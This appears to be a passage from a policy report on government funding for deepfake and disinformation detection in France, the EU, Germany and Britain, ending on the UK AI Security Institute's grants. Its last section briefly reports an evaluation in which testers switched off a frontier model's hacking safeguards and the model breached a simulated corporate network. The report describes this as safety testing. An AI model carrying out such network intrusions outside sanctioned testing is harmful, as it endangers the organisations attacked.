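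The contest format then spread. The Ministère des Armées' *Dossier de candidature Du Défi Cyber « détection de fake vidéo »* is an application form for a contest on detecting fake video. On April 30, 2025, the ministry gave awards in a contest on protecting AI systems themselves, according to its *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The ministry has also started its own work through its new AI agency, AMIAD. The agency advertised a 2025 internship on detecting AI-generated forgeries in images, titled *Détection de falsifications picturales générées par intelligence artificielle (deepfake)*. AMIAD's job is to put such software into service, which neither the grants nor the contests pay for.

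### The 2025 call on resistance

In July 2025 the AID and the ANR returned to foreign influence, this time requiring applicants to propose ways of helping citizens resist manipulation. The ANR's *Appel à projets Accompagnement Spécifique des Travaux de Recherche d'intérêt Défense* (2025), on the theme of "Résistance", drew on a French Senate inquiry that had reported a year earlier. The senators wanted a public policy to make the population more resilient, win what they called the battle of narratives and coordinate the whole government. The call's suggested subjects included psychological inoculation, which means showing people a weakened form of a trick so that they recognize it later.

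Projects were again limited to €400,000 and 18 to 36 months, but the ministry replaced the TRL scale with one for societal readiness, which measures how far a society could accept and use a solution. Teams also had to define indicators showing that their method worked on individuals. Most importantly for deepfake researchers, work on detecting deepfakes or analyzing narratives was "pas prioritaires" (not a priority).

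The ministry gave no reason. It may have thought that its contests and earlier grants already covered detection, or concluded from them that detectors alone would not protect the public. The selection of DeTOX+ a year later fits the first explanation better. Either way, a new team with an idea for a detector had little chance in the call closest to its subject. The winners of the "Résistance" call could start in March 2026 at the earliest, 20 months after the Senate report.

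### What the calls favored and left out

The defense projects focused mainly on prominent targets. Dugelay's examples were the president, journalists and the head of the army, and the image contest's examples were political leaders and soldiers. A detector trained on one prominent person does not help an ordinary person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. APATE came closer to covering such victims, since IDEMIA's list of harms included extortion and online crimes against children, but APATE's test collection of realistic cases concerned fraud.

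The rules also kept out the companies that make most of the generators. Thales named Midjourney, DALL-E and Firefly as typical sources of generated images, all three made by American companies. ASTRID funds only independent companies based in the EU with a French branch, and the image contest accepted only French companies. Foreign partners can join an ASTRID project at their own expense. These limits protect sensitive work, but they make it harder to get the kind of early access to a new generator that SemaFor arranged with NVIDIA.

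Each detector's owner was responsible for keeping it up to date. Applicants to the AID's image contest had to explain how they would keep pace with new generators and present a product roadmap, but the AID expected companies to pay for this work themselves. That could work for Thales, which can sell its detector to banks and other customers who check identities. The SNPS has no such market for its six prototypes, and the ANR's grant for them ended in 2025.

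## European Union calls on deepfakes and disinformation

The French police forensic service chose to join the APATE project. In the European Union's security research, such partnerships are often compulsory, and a team without enough police forces can't apply. In 2021 the European Commission opened two topics on disinformation. It required police partners for one. For the other, it asked teams to work closely with journalists and encouraged them to include media companies, but the topic description set no minimum. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the police rule achieves.

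### From draft topic to grant agreement

Horizon Europe has a budget of €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Civil security receives €1.6 billion (1.7%) of this, according to the European Commission's *Enhancing security through research and innovation* (2021). But the Commission estimates that the EU provides about half of public funding for security research in its member states, so its choice of subjects matters a great deal to police forces.

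Researchers in this program can't propose whatever they like, as they can in the ANR's general call. They have to answer a "topic", a text of a page or two in which the Commission sets out the results it wants and the conditions for applying. The Commission publishes its topics in a work program that covers a year or two. One of them, "Disinformation and fake news are combated and trust in the digital world is raised", went through these stages:

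1. Member states received a first draft of the security topics, dated September 23, 2020, for discussion. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe First draft Work Programme 2021-2022* (2020) contained no budgets, because nobody yet knew how much money the program would have.
2. The Commission adopted the final text on June 15, 2021.
3. Teams could apply from June 30 to November 23, 2021. They sent in 12 proposals, according to DevelopmentAid's *Disinformation and fake news are combated*, a grants database's copy of the official notice.
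4. Outside experts scored the proposals, and the Commission signed grant agreements with two teams.
5. The FERMI project ran from October 1, 2022, to September 30, 2025, and VIGILANT followed one month behind.

Preparation took two years and the research took three. The Commission had fixed the topic's wording more than four years before the projects ended. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month VIGILANT started, but the topic already covered detecting machine-generated text, so the teams could respond to chatbots without a new call.

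Practitioners can influence a topic in several ways. Their governments comment on the drafts, and the Commission pays for networks of practitioners and runs CERIS, a community in which police, researchers and companies meet. Any particular sentence of a topic is hard to trace to one of these channels, so outsiders can't tell how much of the wording came from police forces.

Horizon Europe's general rules also apply. A team needs at least three independent organizations from three different countries, one of them an EU member. The others can come from "associated" countries, which have joined the program by agreement. At least three experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on scientific excellence, likely impact and the quality of the plan. A proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total, so one that scores 5, 5 and 2.5 fails. For innovation actions, which are grants for work close to practical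 use, the impact score is multiplied by 1.5 in the ranking. The Commission normally has eight months from the deadline to sign a grant agreement, the contract that sets each partner's tasks and funding.

### A topic with compulsory police partners

In addition to its general rules, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work program for 2021 and 2022 required applicants on the disinformation topic to show "the active involvement, as beneficiaries, of at least 3 Police Authorities", each from a different EU or associated country. Beneficiaries sign the grant agreement and take on tasks under it, so a letter of support from a police authority was not enough.

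The Commission also required the three bodies to have a legal mandate to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Police academies, forensic institutes, training facilities, and border and customs authorities could join but did not count toward the three. Forensic laboratories, the part of the police most likely to examine a disputed video for a court, therefore had no guaranteed place. FERMI's coordinator, Bavaria's university for the public service, was a training institution, so it had to recruit three police forces as well.

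The Commission expected the work to reach TRL 6 or 7, a higher level than ASTRID funds. It wanted tools that could recognize content from bots, detect machine-generated text in several languages and filter large amounts of material for investigators. Its only performance target was "better than human" accuracy in verifying authenticity. This is a low target for text, because people in the SemaFor study did no better than chance at spotting AI writing. DARPA gave its teams a much clearer definition of success with its pair of rates.

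The Commission expected to fund one project with about €4 million but funded two, which together received €7.4 million. The money came from a €16 million budget that the topic shared with two others, on travel intelligence and on data for crime research. If the budget stayed the same, €8.6 million was left for the other two topics, which the Commission had expected to cost €12 million.

The second grant also fits awkwardly with another of the Commission's aims. The work program favored modular tools that plug into existing systems, "in order to avoid platform multiplication", but FERMI and VIGILANT each built a platform. They did divide the work to some extent, with VIGILANT concentrating on detecting and analyzing disinformation linked to crime, and FERMI on investigation and on estimating what harm might follow. The teams also shared updates and held joint workshops, according to the European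 Commission's *Research projects help combat disinformation ahead of elections* (2024).

### What the police partners changed

The clearest effect is on language. VIGILANT's consortium included police from Greece, Spain, Estonia and Moldova, so its platform had to handle Greek, Spanish, Catalan, Estonian, Romanian and Russian as well as English. Spillane, Scarton and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinguality in the VIGILANT project*, describe how the team tried to do this without enough training data:

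1. They start with a language model that has already learned from text in many languages.
2. They train it further on English examples of one task, such as telling hate speech from ordinary posts.
3. They apply the same model to Estonian posts, although it has never seen an Estonian example of hate speech. Researchers call this "zero-shot" use.

The method works if the model represents an Estonian sentence much as it represents its English translation. It can fail on slang or on insults that exist only in Estonian. Of the nine tools that Spillane and colleagues list, only one had task-specific training for all seven languages, and it was still under development. The detector of machine-generated text had such training for English, Spanish, Catalan and Russian, but not for Estonian, Greek or Romanian. The team planned to build test sets for each language. Without one, an Estonian officer can't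 know how often the software is wrong. The first prototype, due in 2024, supported only English.

The police partners got the languages into the requirement, but delivering them still took a lot of work. An English-only rule like SemaFor's would have let the team spend its time on accuracy, though most of the partners could not have used the resulting tool.

The police also needed different information from the software. Earlier EU projects had made tools to help journalists, fact-checkers and the public judge whether a claim is true. Police forces can act only where disinformation is linked to a crime or a threat to safety, such as a post that incites violence against a minority. They need to know who posted it, who spread it and what might happen next. Some forces had bought commercial software to monitor social media, but according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its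 makers had designed it for companies tracking talk about their brands.

FERMI went furthest in focusing on how disinformation spreads and what harm it might cause. Its platform traces how a post has traveled, estimates whether humans or bots run the accounts that shared it, judges the mood of the replies, forecasts crime and calculates the possible cost of any resulting violence. None of the main tools described in the project's final summary on CORDIS examines images or videos for signs of forgery. A deepfake of a politician would interest FERMI's users mainly for the accounts behind it and the unrest it might cause. This is a reasonable choice for a police force, but forecasting crime from the mood of social media posts is at least as hard as detecting deepfakes, and the summary gives no error rates for the forecasts.

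VIGILANT focused more on detection. Its partners combined nearly 40 tools for text, images, video and networks of accounts in one platform, and reported advances in detecting deepfake images. Many of the tools came from earlier EU projects. The partners explain in their CORDIS report that such tools often disappear when the researchers who wrote them change jobs. They updated the old software and wrote manuals for it, work that few research grants pay for.

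The Commission also wanted tools for social media companies but did not require any of them to take part. VIGILANT planned to collect publicly available data within the platforms' terms. In May 2025, five months before it ended, the project published a white paper on barriers to data access for researchers and civil society, and its partners presented the paper to members of the European Parliament. A rule about police partners could not solve this problem, because the police don't own the data.

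Police forces received little of the money. In FERMI, the Belgian federal police received €116,250, the Swedish police €198,250 and the Spanish interior ministry €101,250, according to *Fake nEws Risk MItigator*, a record in the Finnish research database Tiedejatutkimus.fi. Together that is about 10% of the EU's contribution. The Belgian share is about €3,200 a month, probably less than the cost of one full-time officer. Four companies, Atos, Netcompany, ITML and Ianus Consulting, received 28%. The police could describe their needs and test the results, but others did nearly all the development work.

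### How far the police tools got

FERMI's partners tested the platform in two rounds on three cases: violent right-wing extremism, violence linked to Covid conspiracy theories, and violent left-wing extremism. They reported that users' feedback matched the expectations set in advance. They identified three ways to earn money after the grant: running the platform as a paid service, licensing its parts, and selling advice and customization. They did not name a police force that had bought any of these.

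Netcompany's *FERMI*, a marketing text, describes the tool more confidently, as "now being rolled out EU-wide" after three pilots with live data. In one, the Finnish interior ministry mapped Russian stories about refugees that bots had spread. In another, Belgium's federal police used alerts to move units before a summit. A named Finnish official praises the software. But Netcompany received €331,625 from the project and hopes to sell the result, and nothing in the final summary on CORDIS supports a rollout across the EU. The pilots are better evidence that police tried the software than that any force depends on it.

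VIGILANT set up a "community of early adopters" for police forces outside the consortium. *Three Years of VIGILANT* (2025), published by the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research center, reports that two had officially joined, the local police of Valencia and Portugal's Public Security Police. Thirteen more, from countries including France, Poland and the Netherlands, were taking part in events with a view to joining "once the VIGILANT tool is completed". The report came out on November 4, four days after the grant was due to end. The project had trained officers and published a manual, but whether the other forces join depends on whether someone finishes and maintains the platform.

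The Commission intended the Internal Security Fund, which supports police work in member states, to help pay for putting results from this part of Horizon Europe into use, and it asked applicants to plan for this in their proposals. Money from the fund is not automatic, but DARPA's programs had no comparable fund to support the use of their results.

### Tools for newsrooms and citizens

The other 2021 topic had a narrower subject and a larger budget. The Commission asked in CORDIS's *AI to fight disinformation (RIA)* for tools at TRL 5 or 6 that detect deepfakes and altered content and track their spread. Each team had to choose whether to serve media professionals or citizens. The deadline was October 21, 2021, and 22 teams applied for about €13 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *AI to fight disinformation (RIA)*. The winners included vera.ai, AI4TRUST and TITAN.

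The vera.ai project ran from September 2022 to September 2025 and continued an earlier project, WeVerify, which had set out to build an open-source platform where people could check online content together. EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, describes vera.ai's method as "co-creation", in which researchers and the people who check content for a living design the tools together. The partners wanted software for images, audio, video and text that journalists, fact-checkers and investigators could use in several languages.

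AI4TRUST gave fact-checkers a second job as teachers of the software. The system works roughly like this:

1. Software monitors several social media platforms in almost real time.
2. It flags posts that are likely to be disinformation, based on their text, sound and pictures.
3. Fact-checkers review flagged posts, and their verdicts go back into the algorithms.
4. Journalists and policymakers receive reports that they can adapt to their needs.

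Fact-checkers' corrections give the developers a steady supply of fresh examples. But if fact-checkers see only the posts that the software flags, they can correct its false alarms and not its misses. Suppose the software flags 100 of 10,000 posts, and fact-checkers find that 60 of those contain false claims. The developers learn that 40 flags were wrong, but they learn nothing about the other 9,900 posts. Fact-checkers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged posts to find the misses, and most of the sample would be harmless.

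TITAN instead tried to make people better at checking claims themselves. A citizen who doubts a statement starts a conversation with the software, which coaches them through an investigation with questions suited to their skills. The project planned sessions with varied groups of citizens at every stage. This coaching should stay useful longer than a detector, because asking where a video first appeared helps whichever generator made it. However, measuring whether people keep checking claims after the conversation ends is harder than measuring a detector's AUC.

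The table compares three of the five projects.

| | FERMI | VIGILANT | AI4TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Police | Police | Fact-checkers, media, policymakers |
| Start | October 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Length | 36 months | 36 months | 38 months |
| EU contribution | €4.0 million | €3.4 million | €6.0 million |
| Partners | 17 | 16 and one associate | 17 |
| Companies | 4 | At least 3 | 3, not counting media organizations |

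The AI4TRUST figures come from *AI4TRUST*, a page by FBK, the Italian research foundation that coordinates the project, and from the project page *The interaction between human and artificial intelligence to combat disinformation*. The project page lists seven media or fact-checking organizations among the 17 partners, including the Spanish fact-checker Maldita and the Italian television channel Sky TG24. The team recruited them even though the topic's description didn't require a set number. A firm request for cooperation, backed by experts who score the likely impact, may be enough to bring users in. Fact-checkers may also be easier to recruit than police forces, since many already work with researchers and need grants.

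Continued funding has depended on a series of projects. WeVerify ended in November 2021 and vera.ai began ten months later, so the tools would become outdated in between unless someone maintained them. In January 2024 the EU started AI4Debunk, a four-year project with 13 partners that builds AI tools to help citizens debunk disinformation. Each new grant can pay for updates to older software, as VIGILANT's did, but applicants must also propose something new, and routine maintenance does little to strengthen a proposal.

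### Whether compulsory partners raise take-up

The European Research Executive Agency, which manages many of the grants, argues for the rule in *EU research funding for security practitioners*. It says that without users' input "even the most advanced technologies risk failing", and wants users to help define a project's goals from the first day, contribute to development and test prototypes. It also counts more bodies as users than the 2021 disinformation topic did, including customs, border guards, ministries and hospitals.

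The example in the Commission's 2021 staff paper that best fits this argument is the ATHENA project. Lessons from it led to SCAAN, an app that warns staff of the International Organization for Migration when they enter dangerous areas and helps count them after a disaster. The app had almost 20,000 users in more than 150 countries. The organization had been a partner in ATHENA, had an obvious need for the app and could decide by itself to adopt it.

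Other examples in the paper depended as much on a company with a product to sell. Under an EU project, MARSS developed a system that detects people falling overboard from ships, tested it with more than 7,000 jumps and then put it on the market. Adoption could also be slow even when everyone wanted the result. FastPass, a project on faster border checks, ended in 2017. French and British authorities piloted its results at Calais and Dunkirk in 2018, but in December 2021 the Commission described deployment in French ports as still to come.

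The Commission chose these success stories. Horizon 2020, the program before Horizon Europe, funded 340 security projects, and a handful of good outcomes can't show what share of them reached users. In the same paper, the Commission acknowledged that a project could meet its scientific aims and match EU policy without practitioners ever benefiting. A year later, in a notice for an event on take-up, it admitted to "insufficient hard-evidence" on how knowledge moves from research to the market. Horizonte Europa's *Innovation Uptake of EU-funded Security Research outcomes* (2022) reproduces the notice. At the event, the research institute RAND Europe presented a study of the factors that affect take-up.

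In January 2025, the European Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte issued a broader evaluation, *Study on strengthening EU-funded security research and innovation*, which covers 20 years of projects. It attributes about €33.3 billion of output to the research, a return of 7.3 times the investment. But its findings on take-up are unfavorable. According to SwissCore's summary, *Fostering an EU security research ecosystem*, researchers in a consortium often want to explore early concepts, while practitioners want something close to a finished product that fits their existing systems, so the results don't suit the intended users. Multinationals and repeat participants were also overrepresented, which left less room for newcomers and small companies.

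This disagreement happens inside consortia that already include practitioners, which suggests that including them is not enough. The rule requiring users may still help, because projects without them might have done worse. To find out, the Commission would have to compare similar topics with and without the rule and count the police forces still using the results some years later. That comparison is difficult because the Commission requires users throughout the security program. The two topics of 2021 are a weak substitute, since they served different users at different levels of maturity.

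In VIGILANT and FERMI, police partners brought in languages, types of case and practical tests that researchers might have neglected. Neither project shows that having three forces as partners makes other forces more likely to adopt the tool. The partners' small share of the budget also limits their power to redirect the work if it drifts from their needs.

### From requiring users to helping them buy

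Since 2021 the Commission has focused more on how results are used after a project ends. The 2021–22 work program already had a topic on preparing pre-commercial procurement, in which public buyers pay competing companies to develop something that isn't yet for sale. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025) for civil security includes several topics on take-up and procurement. According to CORDIS, one of them funds services that speed up adoption, including advice on funding and procurement and help with market research for small companies and practitioners. In 2021 applicants had to promise a strategy for take-up, whereas now a separate team can be paid to help with it.

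Another EU project, Engage2innovate, is based on the view that whether police and other users adopt a tool depends on how researchers involve them as well as on the technology. It is developing methods for describing security problems accurately before anyone designs a solution. If teams use these methods, they would address the mismatch described in the 2025 study more directly than requiring a minimum number of partners.

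Police forces can also look for tools without joining a research project. Europol, the EU's police agency, holds Industry and Research Days at which companies and researchers demonstrate their tools. Deepfake detection was one of the main subjects in February 2025, according to a report by Portugal's criminal police (ENACT, 2026). A force that found a suitable detector there could buy it within its ordinary budget instead of waiting until late 2025 for the 2021 topic to produce a platform that still needed finishing.

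## Competitions in Germany and Britain to build deepfake detectors

The EU's police topic on disinformation took five years to go from first draft to finished projects. Germany and Britain ran shorter competitions to build deepfake detectors. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, paid teams for 13 months to build prototypes and had a jury choose between them. Britain's Home Office gave teams eight weeks in 2024, and by 2026 it was mainly testing companies' existing tools.

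### A German contest for still images

SPRIND ran its contest on behalf of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport and called it a "Funke", German for spark. According to SPRIND's *Combating Digital Deception* (2024), the contest opened on September 11, 2024, applications closed on October 18, and applicants presented their ideas to a jury in Leipzig on October 29. The whole selection took 48 days, slightly longer than DARPA gives applicants to write a proposal.

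According to SPRIND's *What Is Actually Real?* (2025), teams had to build a prototype that detects deepfake images, protects against them in advance, or does both. By the end of the competition, the prototype had to cover at least three uses, such as social media, news sites and video calls. It also had to fit into existing digital infrastructure and keep adapting to new deepfake techniques. SPRIND's description contains no target for detection or false alarms.

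The limit to images is a drawback for video calls, because a detector for still images can check a call frame by frame but ignores the caller's voice and any odd movement between frames.

DeepShield, a team from the company Secublox and the University of the Bundeswehr, proposed a method of prevention rather than detection. It used watermarks that forgers can't copy and a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter unnoticed. A newspaper could mark its photographs before publishing them, and a reader's software could check for the mark. The method doesn't depend on knowing the forger's generator, so it becomes outdated more slowly than a detector. But a missing mark proves little, because most genuine pictures would not have one.

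### Twelve teams, then seven

Each team could receive up to €350,000 in the first stage, which lasted seven months, and up to €375,000 in the second. A successful team could therefore receive up to €725,000 over 13 months, more than the five partners in France's APATE project shared over 36 months.

SPRIND budgeted about €10 million and planned for up to 14 teams at first and eight later. In November 2024 it announced that the jury had chosen 12 teams, from Germany, France and Slovenia, out of almost 50 applicants. Seven reached the final, so the teams received at most €6.8 million in total.

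The jury consisted of scientists, industry experts and investors, according to heise online's *Agency for leapfrog innovations seeks radical solutions against deepfakes*. Thies (2024), a jury member, explains in *SPRIN-D Funke* that the jurors kept the approaches with the greatest potential for breakthrough innovation. A newsroom choosing software would care more about whether the software works with its existing systems and who will provide support when it fails.

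SPRIND did not publicly involve possible customers until January 2025, two months after the teams had started. It then invited speakers from Meta, the German news agency dpa and the Green party to explain what customers need. The teams could still adjust their prototypes, but SPRIND had already fixed the task.

### The winning detector

At its third meeting, at the end of November 2025, the jury chose "Cinematic Context Aware AI Image Detection", by a team under the director Christoph Behl that works as itsreal.media. SPRIND's *Deepfake Detection and Prevention* describes a detector that combines hundreds of visual and structural patterns with deep learning models. A "meta-model", trained on the outputs of other models, merges the results. SPRIND has not published the design, but a meta-model generally does the same job as MediFor's fusion algorithms, giving each result a weight learned from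 examples.

Suppose the neural network gives a fake from a new generator a score of 0.2, while the analysis of visual features gives it 0.9. If the meta-model puts 80% of the weight on the network, the final score is 0.34 and the fake passes as genuine. The developers can then retrain only the meta-model on pictures from the new generator. If it now puts 70% of the weight on the visual features, the same picture scores 0.69. Retraining this small model is much quicker than rebuilding the whole detector, but it helps only while at least one of the existing signals can still distinguish the fakes from genuine pictures.

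SPRIND reports that Behl's team had the highest recognition rates for wholly generated images and for genuine ones. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare the winner with the detectors in the SAFE challenge, whose organizers published error rates. SPRIND's claim also does not cover real photographs that a forger has edited, a weak point of SemaFor's tools. The ranking may have involved fewer than seven detectors, since DeepShield's approach was to mark genuine pictures.

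### Small companies and university teams

The other six finalists were DeepShield, Neuraforge, Valid, DeepFOCAS, ClyraVision and a joint team from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the IT security company Secunet. The Secunet team combined several detectors and hoped to classify images even from generators that it had not trained on. CeMOS, a research center in Mannheim, had a similar aim with its ReaLGuard project but did not reach the final.

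Small companies and university groups did best. Secunet, the clearest case of an established vendor among the finalists, worked with a university. Neuraforge also came out of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Its co-founder Anatol Maier developed the method there as a researcher, according to *An AI-powered platform for detecting deepfakes*, a page by Bayern Kapital, one of the company's investors. The software looks for statistical traces in a picture's noise and ignores what the picture shows.

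Neuraforge has the best-documented history since the contest. It renamed itself Neuramancer and raised €1.7 million from investors in March 2026, as The Next Web's *Neuramancer raises €1.7M to bring forensic AI to deepfake detection* reports. Its first market is insurers that receive faked evidence of damage. Insurance was not among SPRIND's three example uses, but insurers lose money to every successful fake, so they often have more reason to pay for a detector than social media platforms do.

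Volker Wissing, the minister who commissioned the contest, hoped in 2024 that the results would soon be in use. In its closing account, SPRIND doesn't mention any public body, newsroom or platform that has adopted the winning detector.

### Britain's five questions

Toward the end of 2023, Andrew Tyeloo, who headed the Home Office's research program on data science and AI, took the idea for the British contest to the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). ACE is a Home Office unit that connects the government and police with technology companies and universities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, joined them.

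The partners wanted to find out what existing tools could do and where the gaps were. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Unmasking deception* (2024) adds that the results were to guide decisions on where to invest in the financial year 2024/25.

In March 2024 the organizers held one workshop for policy officials and law enforcement and another for specialists from industry and universities. From these they wrote five questions, which Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists. In shortened form, they are:

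1. Which parts of a file are fake?
2. How can techniques for authenticating content confirm where a file came from?
3. How can outside data help to detect a fake?
4. How can software help people to detect fakes?
5. How can "commonsense reasoning" help?

The first question matters because many fakes are mostly genuine, such as a real video with a new voice. The third is similar to MediFor's weather check, and the fifth to SemaFor's search for errors of meaning. For example, an investigator might notice that the cars in a clip are driving on the wrong side of the road for the country it supposedly shows.

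Police and government departments thus helped to define the problem before anyone built anything, as did technology companies through the second workshop. But the questions were very open-ended and had no performance targets, so the replies were hard to compare. PA Consulting answered the fourth question with a report, *Deepfakes A Human Challenge*, which discusses public education, cooperation between organizations and human behavior as well as tools.

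### Eight weeks and 17 submissions

More than 150 people attended a briefing in London on May 1, 2024. Teams then had eight weeks to work on a platform with about two million real and synthetic files for training and testing. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services gave practical support. According to a government case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the organizers received 17 submissions and chose six teams for a showcase on July 17. The six teams came from IBM, Frazer-Nash Consulting, Oxford Wave Research, Open Origins, the University of Southampton and Naimuri.

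Four of the six went on to benchmark tests and user trials: Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave, Southampton and Naimuri. Some of their tools were existing products, and others were early attempts to tackle child sexual abuse, disinformation or fake audio.

Frazer-Nash had two techniques. One was an image classifier that explains its results. The other, "Narrative Variance Analysis", addresses the third question by comparing what happens in a video with outside sources. Frazer-Nash's *Taking on the Deepfake challenge in security and policing* (2025) says the company was developing both with ACE, the Home Office and DSIT for operational use. The company also says the organizers shortlisted it "from hundreds of ideas", whereas the government counted 17 submissions.

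The organizers' main lesson was that carefully selected files had been critical to the teams' progress, and that files closer to real casework would have helped. ACE applied this lesson when a defense laboratory and the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser asked it to help improve EVITA, a tool for detecting AI-generated video, text and audio. ACE built a smaller "gold standard" set for testing detectors, including those meant for images of child abuse, instead of another huge collection.

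A separate project examined where a detector would be most useful in a police investigation. Officers told ACE that a single seized phone can hold up to a million child abuse images. A false alarm can do more harm than a miss, because an officer who thinks a real child's picture is synthetic may not look for the child. If 900,000 of the images are real and the software has a false alarm rate of 5%, it will label 45,000 real images as AI-generated. A police force could still use such a detector to decide which images to examine first, but not which to skip.

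The government's accounts don't name any detector that a police force or department bought because of the 2024 contest. The police project was still working toward a trial of an existing product or a proof of concept. The contest was intended to find detectors, but in September 2025 the Home Office minister Jess Phillips told Parliament that a key outcome was a tool for evaluating them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Buyers were to use its measurements to choose between products.

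### Testing finished products in 2026

For the next round, the organizers looked for people who already had a tool that could identify deepfakes "with accuracy, speed, and reliability" (techUK, *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*). The round combined benchmark tests with a four-day live event, which the government paid for and Microsoft hosted in London in January 2026. According to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*, 16 teams worked through five scenarios. The organizers released new files at different moments to see how the teams would cope.

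The scenarios covered identifying victims, election security, organized crime, impersonation and forged documents, according to the Home Office's announcement, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026). These scenarios were much closer to the users' work than the general questions of 2024. The participants included Interpol and members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The government has published neither a ranking nor any error rates.

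In the same announcement, on February 5, the Home Office presented a "deepfake detection evaluation framework". Its partners are DSIT, ACE, the Turing Institute, the culture ministry and the tax authority, according to *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026) reproduces Phillips's description of what the framework measures:

- accuracy, with the rates of false positives and false negatives;
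- resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the detector;
- usability in investigations that involve large amounts of material.

The third point covers something SemaFor's targets left out. The framework can also help buyers who have only the vendors' own figures, since each vendor chooses its own test data. In a market study that DSIT commissioned, the consultancy PUBLIC found that these differences in test data make products hard to compare. It also found that 83% of providers are micro or small enterprises, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*. Few police forces have the staff to test dozens of small companies' products themselves.

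Phillips also told Parliament that the Home Office would not publish the framework, because adversaries could use it to get around defenses (Parallel Parliament). Secrecy makes sense for the test files, as NIST's experience with OpenMFC showed. But the Home Office could keep the files secret and still publish the pass marks and each product's results. Companies need to see the standard to meet the "clear expectations" that the Home Office wants the framework to set for industry.

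The size of the threat is uncertain too. The earlier case study gives "a projected eight million" deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. In February 2026 the government gave the same number as an estimate of how many had been shared. This is probably still the old projection, since it didn't change after the year ended.

### An election pilot

In spring 2026 ACE helped the Electoral Commission, Britain's elections regulator, look for deepfakes before the local, Scottish and Welsh elections of May 7. The Commission wanted to find audio and video that misled voters about the voting process or falsely depicted candidates, such as a fake announcement that a candidate had withdrawn. It planned to have an analyst check every flagged item before it took any action.

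The system examined about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police, the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said in October (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). A detector with DARPA's final false alarm rate of 5% would have flagged about 150,000 of the three million posts, far too many for people to check. The pilot flagged about one in 20,000, so it must have used a much stricter threshold or discarded most posts before looking for fakes.

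The other 137 flags were not necessarily mistakes, because a deepfake can be an obvious joke. A strict threshold keeps the work manageable but lets more fakes through. The number of misleading posts that the system missed is unknown, and the Commission would need to check a sample of unflagged posts to estimate it.

The Commission now wants to warn candidates within three hours of a post's appearance, before it goes viral. It doesn't try to identify the forger first, because that can take weeks or months. Rangarajan considers the pilot useful but doubts that his organization should monitor social media. He would prefer another body to do it and share the results, so it is unclear who will run the system.

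### What the timetables allow

| | Germany, 2024–25 | Britain, 2024 | Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 13 months | 8 weeks | Tests and a four-day event |
| Needed at the start | A convincing plan | An idea or a product | A working tool |
| Payment | Up to €725,000 per team | None announced | None announced |
| Field | 12 teams, then 7 | 17 submissions, 6 shown | 16 teams at the event |
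| Published error rates | None | None | None |

Thirteen months of funding give a small team time to invent a method and revise it if it fails on a new generator. Researchers can enter without a company, and investors can then judge a prototype instead of a plan. But SPRIND's payments stopped in November 2025, whether or not a customer was ready to buy. The jury compared prototypes under the contest's conditions, so a police force would still have to test the winner on its own material.

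Eight weeks is enough time to adapt a product or combine known techniques, as Frazer-Nash did, but rarely enough to invent something new. With such a short competition, the British organizers could quickly learn what was available. But the showcase still came more than three months into the financial year whose spending it was supposed to guide, and 13 days after a general election in which fake videos were an obvious risk.

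The 2026 tests were faster still and more useful to a buyer, but they favor vendors that already have funding from elsewhere. They also can't produce a tool for a need that no company serves. The results go out of date as new generators appear, so the tests are most useful if the government repeats them often. According to Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked whether the government would repeat the challenge, Phillips replied that it would continue to evaluate detectors but did not commit to another round or give a date.

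## The UK AI Security Institute's grants

Britain's Home Office tests software that detects fakes, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. In December 2026 AISI staff reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into their hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company.

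Tests like this can show that a model is dangerous, but not how to make it safe. Alignment research tries to work out how, and the institute believes too few people do it. When the institute launched its largest grant fund in July 2025, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "under-resourced" and said progress was too slow for the pace of AI development. His remarks appear in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it also wanted help from economists, cognitive scientists and others who might never have considered the problem.

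### Three grant programs

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect the services and infrastructure that use AI | Answer open questions about AI security and misuse | Make AI systems act as people intend, or stop them when they don't |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Mostly £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applicants | Universities, businesses, nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits, companies |

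The institute announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024. The program concerned what happens when hospitals, banks and transport come to depend on AI. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute wanted to learn how AI interacts with society and the economy, develop safety methods that work on a large scale, and connect researchers with policymakers and industry.

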